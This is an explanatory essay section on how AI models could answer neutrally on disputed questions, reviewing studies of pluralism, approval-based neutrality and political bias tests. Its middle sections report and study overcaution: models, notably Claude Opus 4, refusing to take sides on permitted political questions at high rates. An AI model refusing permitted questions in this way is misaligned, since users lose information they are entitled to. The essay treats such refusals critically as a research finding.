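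Training on survey data is more promising. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) reports that this training brought models' predicted distributions of answers closer to the real ones, even on topics absent from the training data. Newer and larger models may also predict better without it, since scores on SimBench rose with a model's size and general knowledge. But a model trained on surveys learns to predict what people tell pollsters. If the surveys include made-up opinions or leave out dangerous ones, its predictions will too, so a developer would still need to correct the survey data first.

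## Turning a disagreement score into an answer

Even with a perfect measurement of disagreement, the developer still has to decide what a neutral answer looks like and how neutral the model's answer should be at a given score.

### What a neutral answer can look like

This table shows six ways an AI could answer a user who asks whether a higher minimum wage causes job losses. The wording and figures are invented.

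| Form | What the user might read |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I don't discuss that subject." |
| Hedging | "It may cost some jobs, but effects vary and studies disagree." |
| Balanced answer, equal space | A paragraph on why it costs jobs, then one of the same length on why it doesn't |
| Balanced answer, space in proportion to support | Two paragraphs for the view most economists hold, two sentences for the other |
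| Report of who believes what | "About 60% of labour economists expect small losses or none, and 30% expect large ones." |
| Stated view, disagreement disclosed | "A modest rise probably costs few jobs, though a sizeable minority of economists expect more." |

The last form endorses a position, so it isn't strictly neutral, but it tells the user about the disagreement all the same.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no answer is completely neutral, and that even a moderate view is a political position. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it, four of which concern a single answer. They rate each on whether it is useful, safe, clear and fair to all viewpoints, and whether it leaves the user in control.

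Refusal does well on safety, clarity and fairness but fails on the other two. It can also do harm, for example by keeping members of a minority group from learning their rights. Refusal is fair only if the model refuses evenly. A model that declines questions about one party's candidates but answers questions about the other's is biased, even though each refusal looks neutral.

Fisher and colleagues distinguish refusal from avoidance, in which the model says something related without answering. If a user asks how much of the budget should go to schools, the model might reply that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. The user gets a little information but may be confused about whether the model has answered. Even a relevant fact can mislead, since a user who reads that schools currently get 30% may think the model is recommending 30%. Hedging, which they don't rate separately, has a similar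 drawback, because "this policy may eliminate some jobs" is true whether the number is ten or a million.

They call a balanced answer "reasonable pluralism", after Rawls, and rate it well for usefulness, fairness and user control. Its drawbacks are length and the risk of false balance. Giving the better-supported view more space reduces that risk, but readers may not notice the difference in length or know the reason for it. Stating the level of support is clearer, but a user given a percentage doesn't learn why anyone holds the view, and may mistake its popularity for proof.

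On an empirical question, a stated view helps the user most, because it gives a conclusion as well as describing the dispute. Fisher and colleagues recommend labelling such an answer as non-neutral, but warn that the label doesn't remove the answer's influence. People who know that a model is biased can still be swayed by it.

Fisher and colleagues also tested which forms of answer models gave, using versions that are now several generations old. They thought a plain answer was appropriate for 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o gave a plain answer 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several viewpoints on 69% of the questions and avoided another 17%. A model can therefore be good at writing balanced answers and still give them to questions that call for a plain one.

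### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect a range of views. Researchers still use its terms, for example in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

A model has Overton pluralism if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A developer could find these answers by polling people, grouping similar replies and dropping any group below a minimum level of support.

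Because of the "or" in that definition, a claim can qualify on support alone, however weak the evidence. The claim that genetically modified food is unsafe qualifies because more than half of American adults have told pollsters they believe it, and the case for slavery would have qualified in 1850. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to impose further restrictions, and they acknowledge that a badly drawn window could produce false balance. One remedy they suggest is to state the support or certainty behind each answer, although they note that models at the time struggled to do so. An answer can have wide support but low certainty, as the claim about modified food does, so a model should specify which of the two it is reporting.

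Steerable pluralism means a model can faithfully answer from a particular perspective, such as a Catholic or a libertarian one. The user chooses the perspective, but the developer must decide which ones to allow, and a broad label can reduce a varied group to a stereotype. Fisher and colleagues describe a version called reflective neutrality, in which the system mirrors each user's bias. This would treat users alike in one sense, but it could reinforce whatever they already believe.

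Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. A chatbot matched to American adults in Pew's 2014 survey would tell about 57 of every 100 users that genetically modified food is unsafe and 37 that it is safe. Together, the answers would represent the public, but nearly every user would get a one-sided reply, and most would get the wrong one. This kind of pluralism suits simulated surveys much better than conversations.

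For a chatbot that answers one person at a time, the disagreement rule therefore mostly calls for Overton pluralism. Developers can train for it directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed several community-specific models and another to merge their answers. But coverage of perspectives differs from neutrality, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between the two, according to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026).

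### Three mappings, one question

The disagreement score can change the answer in several ways. With a threshold, the model states the majority's view if dissent is below a cut-off and gives both sides equal space if it is above. With a gradual scale, the model gives each side space in proportion to its support. A rule with two inputs uses the evidence as well as the score.

The formula below illustrates the third option and is not any developer's actual method. Let *s* be the share of people who hold a view, *e* the share of the evidence that favours it, and *w* the weight on evidence, from 0 to 1. The view's share of the answer is

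*x* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *we*.

When *w* is 0, this is the gradual scale. When *w* is 1, opinion makes no difference.

Consider a 200-word answer on whether genetically modified food is safe to eat. Collins reports in *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?* that the US National Academies found no persuasive evidence that the crops had caused health problems. Suppose, then, that *e* for the claim that the food is unsafe is 5%, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. The opinion figures come from Pew Research Center surveys, including the breakdown by education and science knowledge in *Public Opinion About Food*. They leave out people who gave no view and count all scientists who didn't call the food safe as doubters. The threshold is 25%.

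Words out of 200 for the claim that the food is unsafe:

| Population | Think it unsafe | Threshold | Gradual scale | Two inputs, *w* = 0.5 | Two inputs, *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country at the median of Pew's 20 surveys | 79% | 200 | 157 | 84 | 39 |
| US adults with less science knowledge | 72% | 100 | 143 | 77 | 37 |
| All US adults | 61% | 100 | 121 | 66 | 32 |
| US adults with a postgraduate degree | 40% | 100 | 80 | 45 | 24 |
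| US scientists (AAAS members) | 12% | 0 | 24 | 17 | 13 |

The threshold produces the most extreme results. Depending on whom the developer counts, all, half, or none of the answer is a warning. The threshold also treats postgraduates and people with little science knowledge alike, though most postgraduates think the food is safe and most of the other group don't.

The gradual scale avoids sudden jumps, but when the population is American adults, it gives most of the answer to the claim with the weaker evidence. It also can't produce a completely plain answer unless everyone agrees, so even when the population is scientists, the doubters get 24 words.

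Adding evidence makes the choice of population matter less. On the gradual scale, the gap between the top and bottom rows is 133 words. At *w* = 0.8 it is about 27, because the formula multiplies every gap between populations by 1 − *w*. To hold the warning to 20 words while counting all American adults, the developer would need a *w* of about 0.91, and a value that high leaves little reason to run the poll.

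This formula still gives space to a popular claim with no evidence. A developer could instead multiply each side's support by its evidence and rescale the results to add up to 100%. If support is measured among all American adults, the warning would get 15 words, and a claim with no evidence would get none.

Both versions require someone to choose *e* by reading the research and deciding how strongly it favours each side, which is much easier for food safety than for the minimum wage. If the developer polls scientists for *s* and relies on a scientific review for *e*, both numbers largely reflect the same studies, so the same evidence may be counted twice.

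OpenAI's October 2025 instruction to allocate attention by "acceptance and evidential support" doesn't specify how much weight each should get. The table suggests that a model that measured acceptance among American adults and weighted the two equally would spend about a third of its answer on the claim that genetically modified food is unsafe.

### Splitting facts from values

The calculation changes again if the user asks whether the government should allow genetically modified food. The answer depends on both the food's safety and people's values, such as how they feel about altering nature or about companies owning seeds.

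Many opponents of genetically modified food say their opposition doesn't depend on whether it is safe. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin) reports that 64% of Americans surveyed opposed the technology, and that 71% of those opponents agreed the government should prohibit it no matter the risks and benefits. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin), a later survey of 1,599 people in three countries, found the same attitude among 93% of opponents in France and 87% in Germany.

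Suppose the model gives 100 words to safety and 100 to whether the government should allow the food. For safety it sets *w* at 1, so the claim of danger gets 5 words. For the value question it sets *w* at 0, so opponents get 64 words. Critics of the technology get 69 words out of 200, almost the same as the 66 they got when the model treated the safety question as a single dispute with equal weights. But now 64 of those words describe what opponents care about, and only 5 suggest that the food might make people ill.

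Splitting the question is harder if people's values depend on their beliefs about the facts. *No Absolutism Here* (2016), a reply to the American survey, reanalysed its data and found that perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in absolute opponents' moral judgements as disgust did. On this reading, many people who say they would ban the food whatever the risks want a ban because they think it is dangerous. If so, the 64% overstates how many would still object if they accepted the evidence on safety.

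Measures that emphasise distance between opinions, such as polarisation, would give people with extreme views more influence over the answer than mild doubters, even though those people may know less about the subject. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues found that Americans with more extreme opposition knew less about science and genetics but thought they understood the foods better.

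A model can still separate the two parts even when each opponent's exact motives are unknown. It can say that the food is safe to eat, then explain the objections that don't depend on safety. If the user only asked whether the food is safe, the first part is enough.

### Maximum equal approval

The mappings so far allocate space according to how many people hold each view. In 2025, Stray proposed instead asking people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, then choosing the answer with the highest approval that both sides share. He calls this maximum equal approval and presents it as a way to measure Wikipedia's policy of a neutral point of view, under which the main parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article describes their views accurately.

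Suppose supporters and opponents of the death penalty rate four answers from 0 to 100, with these invented results:

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for keeping it | 80 | 40 |
| Argues for abolishing it | 42 | 78 |
| Gives both cases | 68 | 67 |
| Refuses | 35 | 35 |

Both sides approve of the refusal equally, but both prefer the balanced answer, so the rule excludes the refusal. The other three answers are on the Pareto frontier, which means no available answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The rule picks the balanced answer because it has the smallest approval gap of the three. In symbols, if *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval scores and *P* is the frontier, the rule picks the answer in *P* with the smallest |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

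In theory, only one point on the frontier wins. Along the frontier, one side's approval rises as the other's falls. So if the frontier has no gaps, and each side has an answer on it that it likes more than the other side does, the two scores are equal at exactly one point. In practice, researchers can test only a few answers and pick the best of those.

The size of each side doesn't affect the result. If 80% of a country supported the death penalty, the remaining 20% would have as much say over the wording as in an even split. Measured disagreement matters only for deciding which groups count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest deciding this with a rule from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for five positions, any like-minded group with at least a fifth of the population should have a position that represents it.

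### Testing the idea on 7,434 Americans

In May 2026, Stray and colleagues published a large test of maximum equal approval. They chose 20 American policy disputes that depend on values, including abortion, the death penalty and a $15 federal minimum wage. For each, they used ten questions ranging from neutral to strongly slanted either way. They took the questions from Reddit posts and lightly edited them, except for one they wrote themselves.

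Each of these 200 questions got eight answers, 1,600 in total. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Llama Maverick, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each wrote one default answer per question. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three: one arguing for the policy, one against it, and one balanced.

The researchers built the balanced answer by having GPT-5.4 write the two one-sided answers and then combine them. The result was at most 150 words long, with a short opening, a paragraph of equal length for each side, and a closing paragraph on the trade-offs that took no side. Each side came first for half of the questions on every issue.

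The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each issue without knowing which model had written it. Stray and colleagues converted participants' agreement with "I approve of this AI response" into a score, shown here out of 100, where 50 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 75 means agreeing.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
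|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT-5.4) | 68 | 69 |
| Argues the conservative side (GPT-5.4) | 74 | 48 |
| Argues the liberal side (GPT-5.4) | 47 | 75 |
| Claude default | 64 | 70 |
| Gemini default | 62 | 69 |
| GPT default | 60 | 72 |
| Grok default | 60 | 61 |
| Llama default | 59 | 70 |

The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. Approval was less than 10% lower than for answers that took the participant's own side, a drop of about 6 points for each side. The balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than three. This is some reassurance for a company that worries about losing partisan users by being balanced.

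The average obscures large drops in approval among some groups. When the answer included both sides, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Among the few people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 10% complained of false balance and 20% found it unclear or incoherent.

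Default answers from four of the five models were more popular with liberals than with conservatives, and GPT's had the widest gap. General distrust of AI among conservatives probably doesn't explain this, since they liked the balanced answers about as much as liberals did. The lean also varied by issue, and most models' default answers were more popular with the conservative side on school vouchers and on whether the Constitution should protect hate speech. Grok's leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation.

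Grok's overall scores with the two sides were almost equal, but its default answers reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. On nearly every issue, some other answer did at least as well with both sides and better with one. A test that measured only political slant would have rated Grok the most neutral of the five and would not have shown that better answers were possible.

Slanted questions also led to lower approval than neutral ones, so a company that tests its model only with carefully worded survey questions may overestimate how well the model handles real users.

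The study has important limits. The researchers picked the issues by hand and assumed two sides to each, which leaves out people with a third position. All participants lived in the United States, and the questions were about policy rather than purely factual disputes. Participants rated single answers to questions other people had asked. Someone asking about abortion because she faces the decision herself might react differently to a paragraph giving the other side's view.

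### Can approval stand in for accuracy?

Stray and colleagues accept that approval is not the same as truth, but expect their method to favour accurate answers. Each side has a reason to object to the other's misleading claims, so an answer that contains such claims should lose approval. They also argue that most real controversies involve values, and that apparent disputes about facts are often disputes about which sources to trust. They leave the question of whether the method makes answers more factual to future research.

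Their reasoning depends on somebody noticing the mistake and objecting to it, which can fail to happen, as with genetically modified food. Pew found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats on whether the food was safe, so most people in each party presumably thought it wasn't. If a developer used the parties as the two sides, an answer that called the food dangerous could win high and equal approval from both. If the developer instead used believers and doubters as the sides, a balanced answer would probably win, which would make a settled question look open.

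The ratings also warrant caution because they tended to rise and fall together. Participants judged each answer on approval, fairness, bias, how well it summarised the issue and whether it included their view. Stray and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's judgements of the accuracy, fairness and honesty of news all reflected a single underlying attitude. This supports using approval to measure trust, which also rose with approval. But if people's judgements of accuracy mostly reflect how much they like an answer, their approval is a poor check on the facts.

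Stray's flat Earth example shows how far the principle might go. He thinks a model that hedged about the planet's shape with everyone would be tiresome. But if a user believes the Earth is flat, he says the model should include the best arguments for that view, because leaving them out would be disrespectful. He hopes the arguments for a round Earth will prove more convincing. Engaging with the user's arguments is sensible, but if the model presented them as one side of an open dispute, people who believe the Earth is flat would be the least likely to get a plain answer, even though they need it most.

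A developer could avoid much of this by checking accuracy first and comparing approval only among the answers that pass. On genetically modified food, every remaining answer would say it is safe to eat. Approval could then help choose the answer that explains this most respectfully and describes value-based objections in terms that opponents accept. Some doubters would probably approve less of that answer than of one that left the safety question open. We can't tell from Stray and colleagues' policy questions how much approval would be lost.

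## What current models do on divided questions

Researchers could test whether models answer more neutrally on questions that divide people more. They could put several hundred survey questions to a model, many times each, in ordinary conversation, and check whether the share of neutral answers rises with disagreement in the survey. They would need to analyze empirical questions and value questions separately. A model might go by disagreement among scientists on food safety and among the public on the death penalty, and its answers would look inconsistent if compared with a single public poll.

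The most relevant studies record how models answer, how people answer, or both, but don't relate the two. They therefore offer indirect evidence on whether models answer more neutrally when people disagree more, and much of that evidence points to other influences, such as the wording of the request.

### Matching the public is not neutrality

The first large studies compared models' answers to survey questions with people's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced OpinionQA, a test built from about 1,500 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center's American surveys. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it, among Americans overall and within 60 demographic groups. The same year, Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which draws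 on Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey.

The two tests measure distance differently. OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance, *W*, which is the smallest average number of steps people would have to move along the answer scale to reproduce the model's distribution. With *K* possible answers, the similarity score is 1 − *W* ÷ (*K* − 1). GlobalOpinionQA uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answers. If *p* is the people's distribution, *q* the model's and *m* the average of the two, the distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is

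√(½ Σ *p*ₖ log₂(*p*ₖ ÷ *m*ₖ) + ½ Σ *q*ₖ log₂(*q*ₖ ÷ *m*ₖ)).

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The similarity score is 1 minus the distance.

A high score on either test does not mean that a model is neutral. Suppose half a country strongly agrees that the death penalty should be abolished and the other half strongly disagrees. On a five-point scale, three imaginary models would score as follows:

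| Model's answers | Similarity (Wasserstein) | Similarity (Jensen–Shannon) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "neither agree nor disagree" | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Always "strongly agree" | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| "Strongly agree" half the time, "strongly disagree" half the time | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model that always chooses the middle answer is the only neutral one, but it scores no better than a model that always backs abolition. A model that takes an extreme position in every conversation and switches sides at random gets a perfect score.

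Santurkar and colleagues found that the views expressed by models of the time differed from those of Americans overall by about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' views differ on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch. Durmus and colleagues found that models' answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries, and that translating a question into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to the views of its speakers.

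Many later studies test whether models can predict public opinion on request, including SimBench (2025) and Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026). A model could do this well and still take sides in conversation. Other studies examine how a model's own positions change with the language of the prompt. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these. Buyl and colleagues (2026) prompted models in six languages and found ideological differences between languages and between the regions where the models were built. Helwe and colleagues (2025) and Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) gave models the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and both found that the language of the prompt shifted the result.

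### What forced choices hide

The Political Compass Test offers four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues showed that most researchers who used the test on models also instructed the models to choose one of the answers. Without that instruction, the models gave substantively different answers. Their answers also changed when the choice was forced in another way, when the statements were paraphrased, and when the models could write freely.

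Forced-choice questions seriously limit research on a disagreement rule because they prevent a model from presenting both sides, as the rule requires. A chatbot that gives every user the arguments for and against the death penalty must still choose one answer, and a researcher may then report that it opposes executions. The opposite error is also possible, since a model might choose "neither agree nor disagree" on a questionnaire and then argue for one side throughout when a user asks for a short essay.

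Models' answers to forced questions may be too unstable to count as positions. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) cites work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who found that small changes in question format altered models' answers, and that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others. It also cites Moore and colleagues (2024), who found large models fairly consistent across paraphrases, languages and question types, sometimes more so than people. But even consistent answers to forced questions wouldn't show what a model does when the user leaves the form of the answer open.

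### Where models decline to take sides

Triedman and Shmatikov also used forced choices, but they counted how often models refused to choose. They took 107 disputed issues in American life from Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport, and reduced each to two opposed positions. They then told models to choose one, using six wordings for each issue and repeating each wording 15 times. Two of the six wordings stated that neutral responses were not allowed.

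Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, refused more than 30% of the time on 19 of the 107 issues. It refused 83% of the time on gun control, 77% on American socialism, 74% on reparations for slavery, 69% on sanctuary cities and 38% on abortion. The other models refused 0.2% of the time on average.

All five of these issues divide Americans, so the refusals are consistent with a rule of staying neutral when people disagree. But Claude Opus 4 readily took sides on other divisive issues. The five models that Triedman and Shmatikov tested on the full list picked a side in 99.3% of responses about the death penalty. Even if all the other responses were refusals by Claude Opus 4, it refused at most about 3.5% of the time. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 2% for medical aid in dying.

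Claude may have learned in training to be careful about certain topics rather than to estimate how much people disagree. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has used in training since early 2024. One is to provide information rather than opinions on controversial subjects, with abortion, gun control, immigration, social justice and political parties given as examples. The issues that Claude Opus 4 refused most often fit these examples well, and the examples don't include the death penalty or assisted dying. Caution about specific topics can't fully explain the refusals, though, since another trait refers more generally to complex issues on which reasonable people can disagree.

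Claude Opus 4 stopped refusing when Triedman and Shmatikov added arguments to the prompt, even when they included the same number of arguments for each side. Chatbots that search the web routinely add such material, so a refusal rate measured on the question alone may not apply to them.

The added arguments also changed which side models chose. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. When they added one argument in favour, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time, although public opinion about the law was the same in both cases.

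When models did choose, they often leaned heavily one way. In 39% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of answers fell on the same side. Some of the apparent uncertainty on other issues may come from the prompts. The five models opposed the death penalty 82% of the time, and several other issues split exactly 83.3% to 16.7%. A model would produce that exact split if it always gave one answer to five of the six wordings and the opposite answer to the sixth, so one faulty wording could make a model look less one-sided than it was.

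Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, found that newer models also rarely declined to choose. They gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics. Each prompt stated a user's belief and required a yes or no answer to a question such as whether abortion is totally justified. Some prompts also told the model to focus on evidence for or against the user's view. Depending on the topic, model and setting, 0 to 11% of responses committed to neither answer, and the share was usually zero. Three models always chose an answer. The noncommittal responses were concentrated in the topics of abortion and LGBT rights.

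Adas and colleagues suggest that developers may have hard-coded this caution, but they did not test that explanation. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. If someone asks whether abortion is "totally justified", answering no can sound like opposition to abortion, even from a person who supports it in most cases.

The question about LGBT people was whether they should have equal rights in all areas of life. People disagree about that, but under the political criterion from the classroom debate, a commitment to basic rights would settle it. Whether the French Revolution harmed society is also debatable, but that question did not produce a similar cluster. Ten topics are too few to separate the effect of disagreement from that of political sensitivity, but sensitivity fits these results at least as well as disagreement does.

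### How open answers look to users and to graders

Most users get an answer rather than a refusal, so it matters more whether the answer seems neutral. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by the political scientists Andrew Hall, Justin Grimmer and Sean Westwood. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 people in the United States to rate the slant of the answers.

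On 18 of the 30 questions, participants thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans perceived this slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. On average, participants' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

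One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and participants rated its answer as left-leaning. A Google model that the researchers had told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides, then concluded that there was "no widespread consensus" and that states remained divided. Participants trusted neutral answers like this one more and rated them as less biased and higher in quality.

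The Google model's answer gives disagreement as a reason for neutrality, but only after the model was instructed to be neutral. The study therefore shows that users like neutral answers and that a short instruction can produce them. It does not show that models become neutral without one when people disagree. Hall also warns that users may see a false answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted. The approval ratings in Stray and colleagues' 2026 study have the same weakness.

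Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six newer models on writing tasks in July and August 2026, before Sweden's parliamentary election. The tasks covered 107 political issues, such as whether Sweden should adopt the euro or allow more wolf hunting. Most of the issues came from online quizzes that match voters with parties. The researchers combined each issue with 77 tasks, including essays, speeches and social media posts, and with neutral, positive and negative wordings. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the 148,302 responses by the position they took.

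The table shows the number of issues on which at least half of a model's responses to the neutral wording fell into each category.

| Model | Neutral or ambivalent | Entirely in favour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 |

The number of issues with mostly neutral responses ranged from 9 to 77 depending on the model, a large difference that disagreement among Swedes cannot explain, since it was the same for every model. Each model could still be more neutral on more divisive issues, even if models differ in how much disagreement it takes before they respond neutrally. Bruinsma and colleagues did not test this, though they had some of the data to do so. They recorded the positions of all eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the issues, from −2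 for complete disagreement to +2 for complete agreement.

One example is a proposal to introduce a third legal gender. Three parties completely agreed, one disagreed and four completely disagreed, which gives a variance of about 3.5 out of a possible 4. A model that followed a disagreement rule based on the parties should almost always have been neutral. But only 25 of Grok's 77 responses were neutral, while 37 opposed the proposal and 12 supported it. The other five models leaned in favour, with an average score of 0.83 on the same scale. This is weak evidence because it covers a single issue, and one on which the models differed unusually widely.

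The supposedly neutral wording may also have pushed models towards one side. The researchers' example of a neutral request is to write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals, even though some conflict with each other. The five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which suggests that they mainly argued for whatever proposal they were given.

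This also makes GPT's neutrality harder to judge, since a user may want neutrality in an analysis but not in a manifesto. All six models usually took a side when asked to, complying on average with 83–93% of requests to argue in favour and 97–99% of requests to argue against. Bruinsma and colleagues have not yet finished checking the automatic labels against human judgements.

Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), emphasises how close the models were to the centre of Swedish politics. But a model's average position can be near the centre either because its texts are neutral or because its one-sided texts cancel out.

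The comparison also favours parties with milder positions. A model that scored 0 on every issue would be one point from a party that agreed with a proposal and two points from one that completely agreed. The Social Democrats came closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Neutral requests in 16 languages

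The wording and language of a request also affect where a model places the neutral position. Amayuelas and colleagues asked 11 models to write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, they requested ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, and collected about 74,000 in total.

They converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a simple statistical classifier to tell the passages in favour from those against. The classifier then placed the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour), and their average position is the neutral point. If a model's neutral passages about immigration resemble its arguments in favour more than its arguments against, its neutral point is above zero. Each combination has its own scale, so the neutral point shows where a model's neutral passages fall between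 its own versions of the two sides, but not whether those versions are fair.

About 88% of the variation was between passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language. This variation barely changed when Amayuelas and colleagues removed the randomness from the models' output, so it came mainly from differences in the prompts. A single neutral answer is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats a topic. Of the remaining 12% of the variation, language and its interaction with topic accounted for 62%, topic alone for 26%, and everything related to the choice of model for 12%.

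Some of this variation could be a sensible response to local disagreement if models adapted to opinion among the speakers of each language. Amayuelas and colleagues tested whether the language pattern matched cultural values and found no match beyond chance. They also expected language to explain more of the variation on value-laden topics than on technical ones, but the difference was small (8.1% against 7.1%) and not statistically significant. Neither result supports the idea that models adjust to local opinion. But the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell rather than how often models chose to be neutral, so they did not directly test whether models become more neutral as disagreement rises.

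The measure has other weaknesses. Three people who rated passages in four languages agreed only moderately with its placement of individual passages, though more closely with its averages for whole topics. Some prompts also asked models to argue for and against "medical services" and "school systems", which few people oppose outright.

Amayuelas and colleagues also had another model compare the passages in favour with those against. It rated 14.5% of pairs as uneven, and these favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. All 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60–75% of pairs were even.

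Models also hedged more when arguing against a position, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. Two other judges gave different overall rates but found the same concentration on these topics and the same direction. Hedging more on divisive topics can therefore make an answer less neutral if the model hedges only one side.

### What developers' own tests reward

AI companies also test their models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. A model, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias in each answer:

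- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively where there are several legitimate views
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

In October 2025, OpenAI's older models had bias scores of up to 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant.

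OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. That figure includes responses on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and computer code. If 5% of responses concerned politics, close to the share Anthropic reported for Claude conversations in the United States, the rate among political responses could be up to 0.2%, which is still low but 20 times the overall rate.

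Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, 1,350 in all, on 150 topics. A Claude model then grades the responses on three measures. Even-handedness means that the two responses have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The other measures are how often a response acknowledges opposing views and how often the model refuses. In November 2025, Anthropic reported these even-handedness scores:

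| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic checked the grading by having GPT-5 score some of the same pairs. GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader 92% of the time, while people in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Agreement between models is only limited reassurance, because they may miss the same problems.

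Newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that in October Anthropic announced even-handedness scores of 99% for its three Claude 5.5 models. In the site's own test, an outside model judged two of them even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 mirror-prompt pairs. That sample is too small to confirm a rate of 99%, because a model that was even-handed only 92% of the time would still get a perfect score about once in 20 attempts.

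A model can score high on even-handedness without giving neutral answers, because it may argue equally well for whichever side the user requests. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test, but the later Grok 4.3 wrote mostly neutral texts on only 9 of the 107 Swedish issues. GPT-5 scored lower than Grok 4 on Anthropic's test, while a later GPT model was the most neutral on the Swedish issues. The two tests used different tasks and model versions.

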